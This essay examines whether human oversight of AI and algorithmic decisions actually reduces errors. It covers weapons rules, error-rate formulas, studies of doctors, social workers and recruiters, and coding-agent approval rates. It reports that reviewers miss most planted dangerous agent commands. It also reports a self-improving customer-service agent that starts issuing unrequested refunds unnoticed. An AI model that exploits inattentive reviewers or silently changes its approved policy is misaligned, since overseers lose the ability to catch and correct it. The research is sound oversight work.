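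*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) studied agents that improve themselves through memory, new tools and other means, and found that their safety can decline as they do so. In one example, a customer-service agent learns from past ratings that refunds please people and starts giving refunds nobody asked for. An employee who checks each refund separately might find nothing wrong with any of them and not notice that the agent has changed its policy.

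A person can read the agent's notes, which makes oversight easier. A manager could approve new notes before the agent relies on them, delete the one about late payslips, and keep a dated copy of the memory for rollback. Reviewing each note will be difficult if the agent writes hundreds a day. The agency could then restrict what the memory may contain, or clear it after each case and accept a less useful agent. Adding a new tool should probably require separate approval, since a mistaken note does more harm once the agent can send letters.

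The AI Act's recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This description seems broad enough to include memory, though it was evidently easier to apply to systems that retrain a model.

The way people supervise an agent can also change after it is approved. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for problems, which may be sensible. But the figures come from the company that sells the agent, and they do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments. An organisation that approved the agent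 on the understanding that staff would check every action should find out whether they still do.

### Weapons that change their own mission

States have discussed a much shorter rule for weapons. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contains a measure against a weapon that "significantly" modifies its own mission parameters without human intervention. These parameters include the type of target, the area and the duration.

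Some participants in the January consultation were worried about the word "significantly". That September, Mexico, Belgium and others had similar concerns about "substantial" in the passage on reviewing modified weapons, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The next day the chair told delegates that he had used "material" throughout his new draft because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, as the United Nations transcript records. "Material" may be slightly better because it prompts people to ask whether a change would have affected the commander's decision, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold.

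Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) described the measure more strictly, as an assurance that only a human can change target and mission parameters. This version would be easier to check, because a log of the weapon changing any parameter would be enough to prove a breach. Türkiye's reading lets a weapon act within parameters that a person has already authorised, which is compatible with the stricter version as long as the weapon cannot change those parameters.

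An army that prefers "material" could define it by the effect on civilians. In the earlier calculation, a weapon that searched ten square kilometres for one hour met 7.5 civilian lookalikes and made 0.15 wrongful attacks on average. Five lookalikes are there from the start and 2.5 more arrive each hour, so if the weapon extended its own search to four hours, it would meet 15 and the average number of wrongful attacks would double to 0.3. That increase is hard to call immaterial. The army should also compare each change with the values the commander approved, not with the latest ones, because ten successive extensions of 10% would each look minor but together would make the search about 2.6 times as long.

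The weapons rule requires human intervention but no test of the new settings, which is an important weakness compared with the FDA's procedure. An operator could satisfy the rule by pressing "accept" on a larger area. Under the FDA's plan, a change needs no new decision by the regulator, but the new version must first pass the agreed tests. Combining the two would give better protection because the commander would choose among settings that testers had already examined.

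A weapon could also become more dangerous while complying with the rule. Suppose it is still permitted to attack only armoured vehicles, in the same area and for the same hour, but after learning from recent images, it begins to classify tractors as armoured vehicles. Its mission parameters have not changed. Only the review of modified weapons, which states left for later talks, would have addressed this.

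The ICRC wanted to keep requirements that weapons be tested in realistic and variable environments, and that they identify targets with adequate predictability, throughout their life. A weapon that learns during a mission leaves no time for such tests. Until states agree on how to review modified weapons, an army can avoid the problem by freezing the recognition software before each mission and testing any new version before the next one.

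## Testing whether human oversight works

Testing the software alone shows how often it is wrong, but not whether an overseer improves the results. An overseer may correct some errors but also overturn some correct outputs, so a test of oversight has to count both.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, c the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

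e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors she leaves in place, and the second counts the errors she adds.

Suppose welfare software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong, so its error rate, e, is 5%. A case handler corrects half of the errors, which leaves 25. If she also overturns 5% of the 950 right decisions, she adds 47.5 errors on average, and the final error rate is 7.25%, which is higher than it would have been without her. If she overturns only 1% of the right decisions, she adds 9.5 errors on average, and the final rate is 3.45%.

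She breaks even when she adds as many errors as she removes, so that (1 − e)f = ec. Solving for f gives

f = ec / (1 − e)

which is 0.025 / 0.95, or about 2.6%. The limit is low because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. To reduce errors at all, the handler has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If she cannot tell them apart and overturns a tenth of everything, the error rate rises from 5% to 14%.

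The more accurate the software is, the fewer correct decisions an overseer can overturn before she adds more errors than she removes. If she corrects half of the software's errors, that limit is 12.5% of its correct decisions when the software is wrong 20% of the time, but only 0.5% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often some are worse than others. For an officer who reviews proposed targets, approving a strike on a school is far worse than cancelling a lawful strike on a tank. If an army judged one strike on a school to be as bad as ten cancelled lawful strikes, the break-even value of f would be ten times as high, about 26%. People will disagree about how to weigh the two errors, so testers should report c and f separately.

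### Tests with planted errors

Some of the evidence can come from ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the doctor's final decision, then counting changes for the worse as well as for the better. But someone still has to establish which decisions were right. Testers can avoid this by planting known errors.

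If handlers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of c is 50%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. That may be too wide to show whether handlers improve the results. If e is 5% and f is 2.5%, a handler who corrects 40% of errors makes the results slightly worse, while one who corrects 60% makes them better. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many planted errors.

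Measuring f, the rate at which handlers overturn right decisions, also requires testing them on many right decisions. If they overturn none of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is above the break-even value of 2.6%. They would have to overturn none of about 115 before the testers could be reasonably confident that f was below break-even.

The test also has to resemble the handlers' normal work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 12 of 40 AI suggestions to radiologists were wrong, and warns against applying its figures directly to practice. Handlers who notice that a third of the scores are wrong will probably start checking more carefully than usual. But if only 5% of cases contain planted errors, a test with 100 planted errors needs 2,000 cases, which would take 1,500 hours at 45 minutes each.

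An agency could instead plant eight false scores a month in the normal queue and have a supervisor remove each one before it affects a claimant. It would have planted 100 in just over a year, though the software may have drifted or changed by then. It should also base some of the false scores on real mistakes found on appeal, because testers tend to invent errors they already know how to spot.

### What agencies relied on instead

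Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and knew of no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen rely on an official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

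Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges were given software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend or miss their trial. They frequently overrode its recommendations to release people, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In terms of the formula, the police had a low c, and the judges probably had a high f.

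Green did not pool these studies' results statistically, and some were laboratory experiments. Results are more mixed across later trials and one earlier study that he mentions as an exception.

### Doctors working with AI

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer 16 written questions each. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer, with its cited sources, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

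The AI clearly helped the doctors, but the doctors did not improve on the AI. The published counts imply the following results for the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's final answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The AI alone was wrong 12.5% of the time, and the doctors' final answers were wrong 17.4% of the time. The doctors corrected about 34% of the AI's wrong answers, but they also changed about 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones, about twice the rate at which the two effects would have cancelled out.

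Citations affected which errors the doctors caught. When a doctor had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no cited source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The samples are small, but the gap is large enough that testers should plant some errors that look well supported. The questions came from existing medical tests, so the AI may have been trained on some of them, and the doctors had no patient to examine.

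*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The counts imply that they were right in about 91% of readings with the model and 83% without it. But the model's own prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings in which pathologists saw it, or 2.3%. The pathologists made about 460 wrong diagnoses in those readings, and the model was right in at least 340 of those cases.

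According to *AI Consilium* (2026), another randomised trial that year, by Everett and colleagues, found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses but did not show that doctors and AI together were better than AI alone. A hospital that now relies on doctors alone has good reason to give them such a system. These trials offer much less support for relying on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Child-protection workers who met wrong scores

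People did correct a faulty system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault returned zeros for some of the data behind the scores, so workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and examined the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

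The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because after an investigation the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

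Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. The software labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate these. They investigated about 45% of all reports, 66% of those labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The calls themselves may have justified some of the investigations into wrongly labelled families.

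The researchers compared each decision with the score the software should have shown, not with what was happening to the child, so these figures do not give values for c and f. They also studied past records, so they could not tell which features of the job made the difference. They think it helped that the workers could still see the full records and had learned to decide without a score. Staff who have only worked with the software might do worse.

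*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in another American county. Teams of about five social workers discussed 4,681 reports and could consult a similar score for a randomly chosen subset. Children in that subset had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. With the score, the teams sent more investigators to children at risk of harm and fewer to children in better health, but they did not simply follow it.

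The trial compared social workers who had the software with those who did not. For legal and practical reasons, the researchers could not test the software alone, so they estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that workers with the software probably did better than the software would have done alone. This conclusion is less certain than the finding that injuries fell, because it depends on a statistical model rather than a comparison of randomly chosen groups.

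The social workers had information the software lacked, including what the caller had just said, and notes of their discussions suggest that the score led them to look more closely at such details. The dermatologists mostly had the same written question as the AI. An overseer with no extra information has to interpret the same facts better than the software does, which becomes harder as the software improves.

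### Hiring, where nobody knows the right answer

Because hiring mistakes are hard to find, researchers often measure the fairness of hiring software instead of its errors. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, as they filled 58,765 jobs. For each job, the recruiters could look at candidates recommended by AI or go straight to their own search.

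The researchers asked whether suitably qualified women and men had similar chances of selection. Recruiters who searched by themselves produced fairer lists than the AI, and those who checked the AI's suggestions before searching produced the fairest lists. However, the recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, partly based on how difficult a job seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

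People can also pass on a system's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they worked alone, but followed racially biased AI advice up to 90% of the time. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, which may partly explain the better result there.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer under article 14 of the Act has to protect applicants' fundamental rights and cannot simply adopt the developer's statistical definition of fairness. She may therefore be right to reject an output that the developer counts as correct. A test that counted every such rejection towards f would penalise her even when she was right.

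### What an approval rate leaves out

Approval rates are much easier to collect than c and f. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as losing attention after clicking "approve" many times.

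That explanation is plausible, but the approval rate does not prove it. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user rejects exactly those 30, while another rejects 30 at random, which stops about one dangerous action and 29 harmless ones. Both users approve 97% of requests. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a user who approved 97% would be rejecting too many.

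The approval rate is 1 − ec − (1 − e)f, and many combinations of e, c and f give the same rate.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so they do not approve everything. But this figure does not measure how many errors they catch, partly because users may reject a sound plan when they want something else.

Anthropic also ran a more informative test with a planted error. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 16%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

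An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Anthropic used these results to justify making the check the default for many customers. The company has an interest in the conclusion, and the testers were not protecting their own code. The published results also do not show how many harmless commands the testers or the check would have blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

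Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that its decisions are really automated. Green objects that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. Requiring staff to override a fixed share of decisions would guarantee mistaken overrides if the software's error rate were lower than that share. For example, if the software is wrong 1% of the time and staff have to overturn 5% of its decisions, at least four of every five overrides will be mistakes.

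### Evidence before use

Green wants to replace this reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify its plan in writing, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

The agency first has to show that the algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, because greater accuracy would not remove the injustice. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules. People alone should make decisions that need discretion when the algorithm is untrustworthy. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research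 showed that it improved their decisions.

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must then show that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. As an example of public approval, he cites a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

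Green's proposal would change who has to answer for a failure. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Under the proposal, the department's leaders would have signed a document explaining why they expected investigators to catch such errors and what evidence they had.

The child-protection studies suggest changing the proposal so that an agency can run a limited randomised trial after the laboratory tests and before full approval, with public consent and a way to stop it early. Members of the public in a laboratory have no caller to listen to and no experience of the work, so they might fail with a tool that social workers use well. Grimon and Mills could measure the fall in injuries only because a real agency used the software on real families.

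Small agencies may object to the cost of testing. If several buy the same software, a regulator could arrange one test and publish the result. Each agency would still have to show that its own staff had the time and authority assumed in the test.

### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Requiring proof that oversight improves decisions leaves out some of the reasons people want it. Green himself cites the argument that justice for individuals needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He reports research in which people found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, several cardiologists and patients wanted health professionals to check the AI's results and overrule them when necessary. Patients said their trust depended partly on this oversight and partly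 on the model being valid.

Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want another person to have considered her reasons, even if the software would have reached the same decision. A case handler who clicks "approve" after ten seconds has not considered them. An agency that defends oversight on grounds of dignity still has to give its staff enough time to read the file and the authority to act on what they find.

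The right to appeal does not require a person to check every decision beforehand. Suppose the welfare software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Thirty of the 50 people affected appeal, and so do 95 of the 950 whose decisions were right. The official who hears the appeals corrects 80% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones. She removes 24 errors and adds about five, so the final error rate is about 3.1%. This is slightly lower than the careful handler's 3.45%, and it takes 125 reviews instead of 1,000, because the claimants identify many of the errors and bring new evidence.

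However, in this example twenty people who received wrong decisions never appeal, and Green notes that those who do appeal may suffer harm while they wait. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour either. Appeals therefore work best alongside checks of a random sample of decisions.

Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved, but the accountable person need not be the case handler. The head of the agency can answer for the decision to use the software and for its error rate, which a handler cannot control. Green's written justification would support this kind of accountability better than a handler's signature on each claim.

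These reasons may justify oversight that leaves accuracy unchanged, but they have to be much stronger when oversight makes accuracy worse, as it does when the handler's f is 5% and she adds about 22 wrong decisions per 1,000. Deciding whether illness excuses a late form calls for judgement, and there may be no right answer to measure her against. But there is a right answer to whether two payments fell in the same month, and a claimant who loses her rent money because a person overturned a correct result has little reason to value the human attention.
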